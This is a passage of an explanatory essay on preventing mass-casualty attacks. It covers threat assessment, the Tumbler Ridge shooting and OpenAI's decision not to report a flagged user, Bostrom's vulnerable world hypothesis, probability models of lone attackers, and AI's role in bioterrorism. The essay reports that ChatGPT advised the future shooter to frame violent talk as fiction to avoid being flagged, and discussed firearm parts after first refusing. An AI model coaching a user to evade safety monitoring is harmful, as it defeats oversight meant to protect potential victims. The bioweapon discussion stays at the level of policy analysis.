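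The other difficulty is knowing what would have happened without intervention. When police arrest someone early, nobody can tell whether that person would have given up, botched the attack or killed dozens. An undercover officer who supplies a fake bomb may have stopped a murderer or encouraged a fantasist who would never have found a real one. Intelligence services keep some successes secret, and people deterred at the start appear in no record. The true proportion of plots stopped could therefore be higher or lower than the official one.

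### Threat assessment

Police usually can't arrest someone merely for being frightening. In a threat assessment, a team that may include police officers, psychologists and teachers gathers what others know about the person. It looks for a grievance, a fixation on earlier killers, access to weapons and any sign of preparation, and tries to judge whether the person poses a danger, not just whether they have made threats. It then tries to reduce the danger, for example by arranging treatment, removing weapons or having somebody keep in regular contact with the person.

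The best evidence on threat assessment concerns how schools treat pupils. In a randomised trial in 40 Virginia schools, published in 2012, Dewey Cornell and colleagues found that pupils who had made threats were more likely to receive counselling and less likely to get a long suspension if their school used threat assessment. The trial could not show whether the method prevents killings, because school killings are far too rare for a trial of 40 schools to detect a difference.

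Teams can also identify a dangerous person but decide that the case is someone else's responsibility. Before Axel Rudakubana murdered three girls in the English town of Southport in 2024, people had referred him three times to Prevent, the British programme for those at risk of being drawn into terrorism. Each time officials closed the case, partly because he had no clear ideology. Europol now reports more attackers who seem fixated on violence itself, and a programme that screens for ideology will handle them badly.

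### AI companies as witnesses

Someone who would once have written violent plans in a notebook may now describe them to a chatbot, and the company that runs it may be scanning the conversation. Warning signs therefore now appear at AI companies, as they already did in schools, in clinics and on social media.

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated review system flagged conversations in which Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, discussed gun violence. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees then reviewed the conversations. Some employees wanted to tell the police, but Mother Jones reports that the company's leaders decided the case did not pose a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account and did not tell anyone outside the company. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed her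 mother and 11-year-old brother at home, then five children and an educator at the local secondary school, and then herself.

The ban had little effect because Van Rootselaar soon moved to a second account, which OpenAI says it found only after the shooting. Mother Jones, which reviewed part of her chat history, reports that ChatGPT advised her to present violent talk as fiction so that nobody would flag it. ChatGPT also discussed firearm parts with her, once after first refusing. OpenAI banned her without telling anyone, and so lost track of a person its staff had found alarming.

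Local police already knew of worrying behaviour by Van Rootselaar besides what OpenAI had seen, and she had spent time in psychiatric hospitals. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an American on a charge of conspiring with her, alleging that the two talked online every day and that the accused gave her advice and money. The accused has pleaded not guilty. British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the tragedy. After a call, officers might have combined OpenAI's information with their own and looked for guns, or they might have visited and closed the file, as happens with many tips.

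#### What has changed

OpenAI loosened its criteria for reporting users to the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, in late February 2026, OpenAI said a case could now qualify even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, it would refer the account it banned in June 2025. Global News asked exactly when the criteria had changed and got no answer. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon also wanted the company to recheck every message it had flagged in the past year. OpenAI also promised a direct point of contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, according to Narcity's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating*.

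Canadian law had not changed by mid-November 2026. Under existing privacy law, a company "may" tell the authorities about a risk of significant harm but does not have to, according to Global News' *OpenAI’s handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June, would require chatbot companies to adopt "measures to ensure intervention in crisis situations", according to the text published by the Parliament of Canada. That phrase could cover anything from displaying a helpline number to calling the police.

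On 19 November a House of Commons committee was still hearing witnesses on the bill, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026). CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots* reports that officials expected the bill to take about a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up, which would put the regulator's start around the end of 2028. British Columbia's attorney general also wants a change to the Criminal Code. The law professor Robert Diab argues in CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) that existing offences and the bill's new duties would be enough.

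#### The privacy objection

Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues against making companies report what users write in private. If the threshold for reporting is low, the police could investigate innocent people. The case for reporting would also extend to emails, text messages and stored documents, since almost everything people write now passes through some company. He would rather make companies disclose their rules and judge them on whether they followed them. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, the sociologist Mike Zajko says that AI companies already hold large amounts of sensitive information, and that forcing them to share it with the police would worsen existing worries about surveillance. The Department of Justice Canada's legal review of Bill C-34 lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable search among the rights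 the bill affects.

A hypothetical example shows how many innocent people such a rule might affect. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. A filter that caught 90 of the 100 and wrongly flagged only 1% of other users would flag about 100,000 harmless people, or more than 1,100 for each plotter it caught. Human reviewers can remove most of these mistakes, but they see only what users have typed, and novelists and frightened teenagers also type violent things.

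The objection is stronger against a duty to monitor than against a duty to report. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had already read the messages and judged them bad enough for a ban, so calling the police would have required no further monitoring. A reporting duty limited to such cases would resemble the one California's courts placed on psychotherapists in the 1970s. They ruled that a therapist who knows a patient is a serious danger to someone must take steps to protect the potential victim. If companies could avoid the reporting duty by not reading messages, it would give them a reason to monitor less. It would also miss anyone who runs an open-weight model at home, where no company sees the conversation.

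Geist's proposal also faces resistance. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the case. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the company has asked a court to review the order.

### Arrest, prison and secure hospitals

Prison prevents attacks by keeping dangerous people away from potential victims. EU courts reached 505 verdicts in terrorism cases in 2025, with 406 convictions and 99 acquittals. Some acquittals may result from police stepping in early, because waiting for conclusive proof of a plot risks letting the attack happen.

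Most prisoners are eventually released, and Europol lists the release of convicted terrorists among its concerns because some have skills and experience. Few seem to return to terrorism. The researcher Thomas Renard, who followed more than 500 convicted jihadists in Belgium, put the share who did below 5 per cent. One exception was Usman Khan, who murdered two people at an event about rehabilitating offenders in London in November 2019, less than a year after leaving prison. Some countries let courts extend a sentence for as long as the prisoner remains dangerous, so Norway can keep holding Breivik after his initial 21 years.

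Secure hospitals hold people who are dangerous because of a mental disorder and release them when they seem better. Doctors can also detain some patients who have committed no crime. That power needs limits because the great majority of mentally ill people never attack anyone, and doctors are poor at predicting which few will.

Neither institution does much to prevent a first attack by someone with a clean record. The threat of prison also does little to deter people who expect to die, as the 11 September hijackers and the Germanwings co-pilot did.

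### How much failure a society can tolerate

Every control described here lets some people through, and societies live with that because most attackers kill few people. Suppose there are 100 plots and the controls stop 90. If the other ten kill 10 people each, 100 people die, which is terrible, but a country can survive it. If they kill a million each, 10 million die, even though the controls stopped the same share of plots.

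The table shows the effect of better controls. The last column gives the chance that at least one of the 100 plots succeeds, 1 − s^100, where s is the probability of stopping each plot.

| Share of plots stopped | Expected deaths at 10 per success | Expected deaths at 1 million per success | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 10 million | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 10 | 1 million | 63% |
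| 99.9% | 1 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 99.9999% | 0.001 | 100 | 0.01% |

The controls would have to stop all but one in a million of the million-victim plots to bring expected deaths from them down to the original 100. No police force comes close to that. Watching everyone all the time might bring police closer, but it would clearly restrict people's freedom.

Adding layers of protection helps if they fail independently. If weapons controls stop nine plotters in ten, and detection stops nine in ten of the rest, only one in 100 gets through. An insider who already has the dangerous material skips the first layer and so has a one in ten chance of getting through. The layers can also interfere with each other. After 11 September, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out, and in 2015 one of those doors kept the captain of a Germanwings flight from returning to the controls.

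## Who would use an easy weapon of mass destruction, and what follows from their number

Policing and vetting have been good enough partly because a weapon that could kill a million people is very hard to get. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if such a weapon became easy to get, civilisation would probably not last without far stronger policing, because somebody in a large population will want to use it. Whether he is right depends on whether such a weapon could become easy to get and on how many people would use one.

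### Easy nukes

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of the atomic bomb. Physicists later found that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group has ever had one. Szilard could not have known this in 1933. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead discovered an easy way for anyone to set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery.

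Szilard would want to keep the method secret, but he could persuade other physicists to keep quiet only by telling them why, and some of them would talk. A government could ban nuclear physics, but the students it expelled would wonder what was so dangerous, and some would work it out. Foreign scientists would also find the method on their own. Seizing the materials would be no easier, since glass, metal and batteries are everywhere.

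Bostrom expects many cities would be destroyed by nihilists, extortionists, people with a grievance and people who just wanted to see what would happen. In the version he calls optimistic, the survivors leave the cities, give up glass and electricity, and live under constant surveillance, with penalties as harsh as execution on the spot for possessing forbidden materials.

Governments have kept nuclear weapons away from terrorists largely by guarding the materials, which was possible only because the materials happen to be scarce.

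### The argument, premise by premise

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn and never being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, it is the claim that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

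That condition is Bostrom's description of the present world. States can't watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from committing a terrible crime, and they have no reliable way to solve global problems when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary widely. Many mostly pursue their own interests, and a few, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He uses "devastation" to mean something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

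Several kinds of technology could do this. A new weapon might reward whichever superpower struck first, millions of people might each do slight damage that adds up to a catastrophe, or a physics experiment might go wrong in a way nobody foresaw. Bostrom calls the danger from malicious individuals and small groups a Type-1 vulnerability. The argument that the world has one goes roughly like this:

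1. Technology keeps developing.
2. It eventually produces a weapon that is extremely destructive and easy to use.
3. Neither secrecy nor control of materials keeps the weapon out of people's hands.
4. The police can't stop everyone who tries to use it.
5. Enough of the people who could use it would do so.

Premise 4 is the safest, since no police force has ever stopped every plot. Premise 3 would hold for easy nuclear weapons, though it fails for real ones. Premise 2 is a guess about things nobody has invented. Bostrom doesn't say whether the whole hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

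How many people count as "enough" in premise 5 depends on the weapon. Suppose five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive that, although a rich terrorist group would become much more dangerous. If the same effort could produce a disease that killed billions after a single release, he expects civilisation would last only a few years, because only one group would have to succeed once. Easy nuclear weapons fall in between because they might destroy hundreds of cities, but only if hundreds of people each used one.

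In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen calls the opposite view the Friendly World Hypothesis. On this view, technology is extremely unlikely to make ruin nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are. Many positions lie between the two, and Nielsen doubts that most people who work on advanced technology have thought hard about which one they hold.

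Nielsen also argues that ignorance can make a world look safe. He imagines a planet where the air is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and the sand is magnesium with a thin inert coating. The inhabitants have hardly ever seen a fire. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so anyone who learned enough chemistry to light the sand could burn everything for miles around. He adds that whether such a "recipe for ruin" exists depends on more than physics. For example, whether a given germ can cause a pandemic depends partly on which antibodies people already have.

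### Who would press the button

*Agential Risks*, a 2016 paper by Torres, considers who would press a "doomsday button" if every citizen had access to one. To cause human extinction on purpose, a person would have to accept their own death and want everybody else to die. This rules out nearly all terrorists and governments. In *Who would destroy the world?*, an article from the same year, Torres points out that the Irish Republican Army wanted to reclaim Northern Ireland and Islamic State wanted to rule the Middle East, which neither could do if humanity were extinct.

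Torres finds people with private grievances especially worrying because they are probably the most numerous type. In 1999 Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold killed 12 students and a teacher at Columbine High School in Colorado, and then themselves. They had also planted propane bombs that could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria, but the bombs failed to explode. Torres believes the two would have pressed the button. That is plausible, given how little they cared who died, but nobody can know whether their hatred of a school would have extended to all of humanity.

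Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder, wanted to destroy property more than to kill people. After a long planning dispute with his town he armoured a bulldozer, and in June 2004 he spent more than two hours knocking down buildings. The police could not stop him, but he was the only person who died. Torres asks what somebody like him would do if his grudge were against civilisation.

Other people have wanted mass death for the sake of an idea. In 1972 police in Chicago arrested two students who had founded a group called R.I.S.E. and planned to use disease to wipe out most of humanity, so that a chosen few could start again in harmony with nature. Some of their recruits had informed on them. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in Tokyo, also expected an apocalypse that its faithful members would survive. Ted Kaczynski, the American recluse known as the Unabomber, wanted industrial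 civilisation to collapse but did not want humanity to die out. He posted and planted bombs for 17 years, killing three people.

Torres also lists negative utilitarians, who believe that morality consists in minimizing suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that this seems to favour painlessly destroying the world, because no one would be left to suffer. Smart meant this as an objection to the theory, and no negative utilitarian is known to have tried it. Torres includes them because they would become dangerous only once the means to destroy the world existed.

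Almost nobody in these examples clearly passes Torres's test for who would cause extinction. R.I.S.E. and Aum planned to survive, and Kaczynski wanted survivors. But they could all belong to Bostrom's residual, because his threshold is only 15 per cent of humanity. Bostrom also thinks al-Qaeda would probably have used a nuclear or biological weapon if it had one. Far more people would therefore destroy an enemy's city than kill everyone, and the size of the residual depends on which of these acts the weapon makes possible.

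### Wishes and attempts

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred from using an easy weapon of mass destruction, though he does not derive that rate from data. It would mean more than 8,000 such people worldwide.

Surveys give much higher numbers. The political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux developed a questionnaire to measure what they call the "need for chaos". In results first circulated in 2018, about a quarter of the Americans surveyed agreed that society should be burned to the ground, and about 40 per cent agreed with the thought "just let them all burn" about political and social institutions. A later study in four English-speaking countries found that some high scorers wanted to rebuild society, while others seemed to enjoy destruction for its own sake.

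A quarter of American adults is more than 60 million people, and they are plainly not burning society down. Agreeing with an angry sentence is easy, and many respondents were probably just expressing contempt for politicians. Surveys are also bad at counting very rare people, because a few respondents joke or click at random. In a 2022 Pew Research Center online poll that anyone could join, 12 per cent of respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. With that many false answers, researchers could not distinguish a group that makes up one in a thousand people from one that makes up one in a million.

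Even sincere wishes rarely lead to action. When the psychologists Douglas Kenrick and Virgil Sheets questioned students in the early 1990s, most admitted fantasising about killing somebody, but very few people ever commit murder. To act, a person has to keep wanting to kill for long enough to prepare, and overcome fear, laziness and any sympathy for the victims.

Counting past attempts could instead produce an underestimate, because people may not attempt what they think is impossible. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that past bioterrorism was rare and weak mostly because of technological limits, and that many people and groups would be motivated to attempt it if the means were widely available. If that is right, the historical record is weak evidence of how many would act. The short list of past plots could mean that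 many people wanted to cause mass destruction but lacked the means, or that hardly anyone wanted to.

Public mass shootings in the United States offer a partial check, because guns are easy to get there and many people could carry out such an attack. The criminologist Adam Lankford counted 90 public mass shooters in the country between 1966 and 2012, each of whom killed at least four people. That is about two a year in a population that averaged about 250 million, or one person in 130 million per year. Most of these killers wanted to shoot particular kinds of people or a limited number of strangers, so the rate at which people would try to destroy the world should be lower. But a weapon that killed at a distance might attract people who could not bring themselves to shoot anyone.

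### What the number of people does to the risk

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that as a technology spreads, thousands or millions of times more people may be able to use it, which raises the chance that one of them has the very rare wish to kill everyone. *Exaggerating the risks*, a series of posts that disputes high estimates of existential risk, quotes his argument.

The mathematics is short. Let N be the number of people able to act, and p the probability that any one of them does so successfully in a given year. The chance that a particular person does nothing is 1 − p. If people act independently, the chance that all N do nothing is (1 − p)^N. So

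Chance of at least one event in a year = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The table uses a p of one in a million and assumes that nothing changes from year to year.

| People able to act (N) | Chance of an event in one year | Chance in 100 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 1,000 years |
| 10,000 | 1% | 63% | 100 years |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | More than 99.99% | 10 years |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | Almost 100% | 1 year |

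The risk rises from the first row to the last only because more people have the means, not because anyone is more malicious. While N × p is small, the yearly risk is almost exactly N × p, so doubling the number of people doubles the risk. Once N × p passes about 1, an event in any given year is likely, and adding people can't make it much more likely.

Bostrom's one in a million is the share of people who are willing, whereas p also depends on how often a willing person tries and how often an attempt succeeds. Suppose one person in a million is willing, one in ten of those tries in a given year, and one attempt in ten succeeds. Then p is one in 100 million, and a million people with access would produce an event about once a century.

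At the rate for American mass shooters, one in 130 million people a year, a million people with access would again produce an event about once a century. If all 250 million people in the country had access, there would be about two a year. Universal access would therefore be dangerous even if very few people are malicious, while a fairly high rate of malice may be tolerable if only a few thousand people have access.

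The same formula applies to accidents. Torres imagines 500 people with a doomsday button, each with a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. The chance that at least one of them does so within a decade is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99 per cent. Torres concludes that accidents could be a greater danger than deliberate attacks, because anyone with a button could press it by mistake and very few would press it on purpose.

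Involving more people can also make a plot more likely to be exposed. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* uses the same formula to estimate how soon a conspiracy leaks, with N as the number of conspirators and p as each one's chance of exposing it. If each member has a 5 per cent chance of exposing a plot in a year, the chance that it is exposed within the year is 40 per cent for a plot of ten people and 99 per cent for a plot of 100. The world is therefore safest when few people have access to a weapon and using it requires many.

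### How long would a civilisation last?

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos applies this kind of reasoning to whole civilisations. His model has two parameters, one for how lethal a civilisation's biotechnology is and one for how its members behave, which he calls "psychosociology". He uses data from PubMed, a database of biomedical publications, to inform the first. The model gives human civilisation a median survival time of decades to centuries, even with optimistic values for its members' behaviour.

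It takes very little malice to get a result like that. If the yearly risk stays at N × p, half of all civilisations end within about 0.69 / (N × p) years. With a million people able to end civilisation, half would end within 100 years if p were only about one in 144 million, which is close to the rate at which Americans have become mass shooters.

Sotos also offers a solution to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of other civilisations in such a large and old galaxy. He calculates that only one civilisation in 10^24 would be left after 80 times the median survival time. A constant risk would give this result, because it halves the number of survivors in each median survival time, and halving 80 times leaves about one in 1.2 × 10^24.

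Such an extreme number depends on the risk never falling. If the median were 100 years, the risk would have to stay the same for 8,000 years, during which nobody invented a good defence or took the means away from most people. If the risk instead started at 1 per cent a year and halved every 50 years, the yearly risks would add up to about 0.72 over all future time, and the chance of surviving for ever would be e^−0.72, or 49 per cent. The extreme number also depends on every civilisation facing the danger. If one in ten lived in Nielsen's friendly world, about one in ten would survive.

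Sotos's median is harder to dismiss than his answer to the Fermi paradox, because a period of high risk could cause its damage without lasting thousands of years, and the first century would matter most.

### Many steps or few

The formula uses the same p for everybody, but a government laboratory is more likely to succeed than an angry student. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models biological risk in a way that allows for this difference. An actor has to complete a chain of steps, and failing at any one of them ends the attempt. The chance of completing a step rises with the actor's power, roughly its resources and skill, along an S-shaped curve, so weak actors nearly always fail, strong ones nearly always succeed, and the chance climbs steeply in between. In the model, power follows a power law like the one for the size of terrorist attacks, with many weak actors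 and a few very strong ones.

*Who Should We Fear More* concludes that if a biological event occurred, the culprit would probably be a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps needed to cause such an event falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

Suppose, for example, that 100,000 amateurs and ten powerful organisations all try, and that each amateur has a 10 per cent chance of completing any given step, while each organisation has a 90 per cent chance.

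| Steps needed | Expected successes, 100,000 amateurs | Expected successes, 10 organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 9 |
| 3 | 100 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 5.9 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 4.3 |

Each extra step reduces the amateurs' successes by 90% but the organisations' by only 10%. Removing steps, for example through a service that does part of the work for its customers, therefore helps amateurs far more than it helps governments.

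Sandberg and Nelson also found that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits how many people succeed. Suppose the amateurs have a 90 per cent chance at each of seven steps and a one in a million chance at the eighth. The expected number of successes among all 100,000 of them is then 0.05. Making the seven easier steps certain would raise this only to 0.1, whereas making the hard step as easy as the others would raise it to about 43,000. A technology that helps with almost every step may therefore make very little difference until it helps with the hardest one.

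Montague, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* that there is such a step. He describes Sandberg and Nelson as having found that amateurs pose most of the danger, which is not what their abstract concludes. His objection still matters, because such a step would keep amateurs out even if the rest of the chain became short and easy.

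He claims that nobody can calculate how a truly new biological agent would spread in the outside world, because that depends mostly on the world and only slightly on the agent. Finding out would take repeated, slow and expensive testing, which he estimates is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps. He argues that better biotechnology or AI would not remove this obstacle, because the testing is needed to supply data about the world, not intelligence. Only an organisation with both large resources and a deliberate wish to do harm could overcome it. Most states have easier ways to make war, so he thinks the remaining candidates are ideological groups the size of Aum Shinrikyo. He wants governments to look for the traces that such a large project leaves and worry less about restricting access to laboratory tools.

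Montague uses a model because, he says, there is no empirical data, so his estimate of how hard the step is remains a judgement. If he is wrong about it, most of his reassurance about amateurs no longer holds. The model also covers only new agents. He accepts that familiar ones are dangerous too, though less so because doctors already know how to respond to them.

The disagreement affects which potential attackers get attention. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes an article by Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, co-author of the chain model. Hersman and Nelson welcome AI companies' work on pandemics but complain that it concentrates on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Their complaint fits the chain model as long as the chain has many steps.

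### Is technology heading that way?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. In a 2018 blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he notes that many people in the technology world believe guns, poisons, germs and computer hacking are letting smaller and smaller groups do more and more damage. He says he has not seen a data series that shows this for any of them.

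Hanson quotes Anders Sandberg, co-author of the chain model, who had looked for such a trend. Sandberg plotted the military historian Trevor Dupuy's index of the theoretical lethality of weapons, which rose faster and faster up to the hydrogen bomb. But a Kalashnikov rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. He reported no strong trend in the damage small actors do. The record of lone attackers, whose worst death toll has risen about fourfold in a century, is consistent with this.

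Hanson's doubt counts heavily against the claim that the world is steadily becoming more vulnerable, but he acknowledges that Bostrom does not make that claim in his paper. A black ball could arrive suddenly, and a chart of bomb sizes up to 1944 would not have predicted Hiroshima. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the time, said as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy knew a lot about existing explosives, but the bomb depended on physics that was only a few years old.

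If a flat trend is not evidence against the hypothesis, as this defence holds, it is hard to say what would be, except an end to invention. It seems fairest to treat the long record without a black ball as weak evidence that black balls are rare. That evidence is even weaker for new fields, since most of what people can now do with genes or software was impossible during the earlier parts of the record.

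### Do attackers act independently?

The formula assumes that people decide independently, but killers imitate each other. Many later school shooters studied Columbine. Bostrom expects similar imitation with easy nuclear weapons, because after the first attack everyone would know that a person could destroy a city.

Imitation and conspiracy bunch attacks together, and whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on the weapon. Suppose each of a million people has a one in a million chance of attacking in a given year, for an average of one attacker a year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one attack in a year is 63 per cent. If they instead belong to groups of ten whose members always act together, there are only 100,000 groups, so the chance of any attack falls to 9.5 per cent, but each attack has ten attackers. Bunching therefore lowers the risk to civilisation if a single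 attacker can end it, but raises the risk if that takes many attackers at once, as with easy nuclear weapons.

People also react to attacks. After the first destroyed city, governments would impose bans and search homes, and p would fall for everyone who had not yet acted. Societies have usually learned this way, but a society can learn from the first attack only if most of it survives.

A mistaken estimate of p also links the risks, because the same mistake applies to everyone at once. Suppose p is equally likely to be two in a million or practically zero. The average is still one in a million, but with a million people able to act, the chance of an event within a century is about 50 per cent instead of almost 100. Nobody knows p to within a factor of a thousand, so the near-certainties in the table describe what would happen if the assumptions were true, and are not forecasts.

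### Could there be fewer such people?

Most proposals for dealing with a Type-1 vulnerability target the weapon or try to catch people who attempt to use it. Bostrom mainly considers extremely effective policing. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, suggests reducing the number of people who would want to use it. He points out that the membership of this group can change, so it makes sense to ask what leads people to join it.

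Ćirković proposes that totalitarian rule radicalises a significant part of the residual, and that limiting such rule and deradicalising its victims would shrink the residual. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye, a young astrophysicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and later invites aliens to invade Earth.

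Bostrom had already argued that shrinking the residual would achieve little, estimating that halving it would cut the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that nobody knows how destructive a black ball would be. A weapon that lets an average person kill at least a million people might let that person kill a hundred million or everyone alive, and he treats each tenfold step as about equally likely. The number of users needed to devastate civilisation is therefore uncertain by a factor of roughly 10,000, or four tenfold steps. Halving the residual helps only if the number needed falls between the new size and the old one. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of a tenfold step, so the chance of this is about 0.3 out of four, or 7.5 per cent.

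That calculation assumes everybody already has the weapon. When few people have access, reducing the number of willing people lowers the risk much more. If N × p is 0.001, halving that number halves the yearly risk, from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent. If N × p is 10, the same change lowers the yearly risk only from 99.995 to 99.3 per cent. Bostrom accepts something close to this, because he thinks screening applicants could help while a new technology is confined to a particular kind of laboratory. Ćirković's proposal is therefore most useful early on, and it could gain time even if it never reduced the residual to zero.

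The evidence that totalitarianism is the main cause is thin, and Ćirković takes it largely from a novel. Harris, Klebold, Heemeyer, Kaczynski and the founders of R.I.S.E. all grew up in the United States, and Aum Shinrikyo recruited its first members in democratic Japan. Dictatorships hide such cases, so the known examples may be unrepresentative. But isolation, private grievances and apocalyptic beliefs explain these people's actions at least as well as political oppression does.

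Ćirković's warning about surveillance does not depend on totalitarianism being the main cause. He fears a vicious circle in which governments watch people more closely to catch the residual, and the watching turns more people against society. In the formula, surveillance that stopped half of all attempts would achieve nothing if it also doubled the number of people making them.

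## Biological weapons and what AI adds to a lone attacker

An epidemic can go on killing after the attack that started it, because each infected person can infect others, whereas a bomb or a fire kills only the people near it. A contagious pathogen is therefore the main candidate for a weapon that a small group could use to kill far more people than the 2,977 who died in the 11 September attacks. As far as anyone knows, no small group has ever started a deadly epidemic.

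### Why an epidemic could break the record

Epidemiologists measure contagion by the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. Suppose an attacker infects ten people. If each case leads to 0.8 new ones, the outbreak dies out after about 50 cases, or 10 / (1 − 0.8). If each case leads to two, the tenth round of new infections has about 10,000 cases and the 17th has more than a million. Immunity, quarantine and frightened people staying at home would slow the spread. But the attacker does the same amount of work in both examples, so the death toll no longer depends on how many attackers there are.

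Biological attacks have killed very few people so far. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025), a report for the AI policy institute GovAI, cites a count of nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019, five of them from the anthrax letters. It puts the average death toll of a natural epidemic at about 300,000. To kill 1,000 people a year with germs that do not spread between people, attackers would need about ten attacks that each killed 100, and governments would presumably react after the first few.

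Anthrax, which does not normally spread from person to person, is a partial exception. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, estimated that a very large anthrax attack on Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people. Such an attack would take about 20,000 times as much anthrax as the 2001 letters contained. Righetti thinks a moderately well-funded group might manage it but a lone attacker could not.

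Contagion also deters many attackers, because a disease that spreads will reach their own side. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State both steered their scientists towards weapons that don't spread. A lone attacker with no side to protect may be less deterred.

### Aum Shinrikyo's failed programme

Aum Shinrikyo made the most determined attempt by a private group so far. The cult had assets worth between $500 million and $2 billion in today's money, and Righetti cites an estimate that it spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. It also had science graduates and its own buildings, and the police largely left it alone for years.

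From 1990 the cult tried to produce botulinum toxin and anthrax, and it several times released what it had made in and around Tokyo. Nobody is known to have died from these releases. The cult then put more effort into chemical weapons, and its nerve gas killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994, the year before its attack on the Tokyo subway.

Several things went wrong with the cult's biological programme. Scientists who later examined anthrax from a 1993 release found a strain used in animal vaccines, which is practically harmless to people, so the cult had apparently never obtained a dangerous one. Contamination probably spoiled some of its other work. Seiichi Endo, who ran the programme, had been a graduate student in biology, but his training did not cover most of the work.

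The cult's organisation made these problems worse. The security analyst Richard Danzig and his colleagues interviewed former members in prison. They concluded that the cult's hierarchy made it easy to start and fund the weapons programmes but distorted their development. Members reported to a guru who expected success. Secrecy also kept them from asking outside experts what they were doing wrong.

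Aum's chemists made nerve gas under the same guru and the same secrecy, so bad organisation can't fully explain why the cult's biological weapons work failed. Biology was also harder for them than chemistry. This is only one case, and laboratory methods have become simpler since the 1990s. A capable AI adviser could have answered the questions that Aum's members dared not ask outsiders, but it could not have supplied a dangerous strain, and members might still have kept bad news from their leader.

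### Skills that instructions don't convey

Tacit knowledge is skill gained by practice that written instructions do not convey. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, gives the example of the most basic task in a biology laboratory, moving a small amount of liquid between containers. The result depends on the angle and speed of the hand, the thickness of the liquid, and the humidity of the room, and some students need more than 50 attempts to get it right. Biologists mostly learn such skills from someone standing next to them. If a lack of this kind of skill is what stops would-be attackers, an AI system that only provides instructions faster than a search engine will not help them much.

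Experts disagree about how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. Some of the people Righetti interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to rebuild a known virus outside their own specialty. Others thought most novices could do it with online courses. Those who doubt it is much of a barrier point out that many of the standard examples come from the 1980s and 1990s, and that companies now sell kits for work that once took practised skill.

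### The largest laboratory trial

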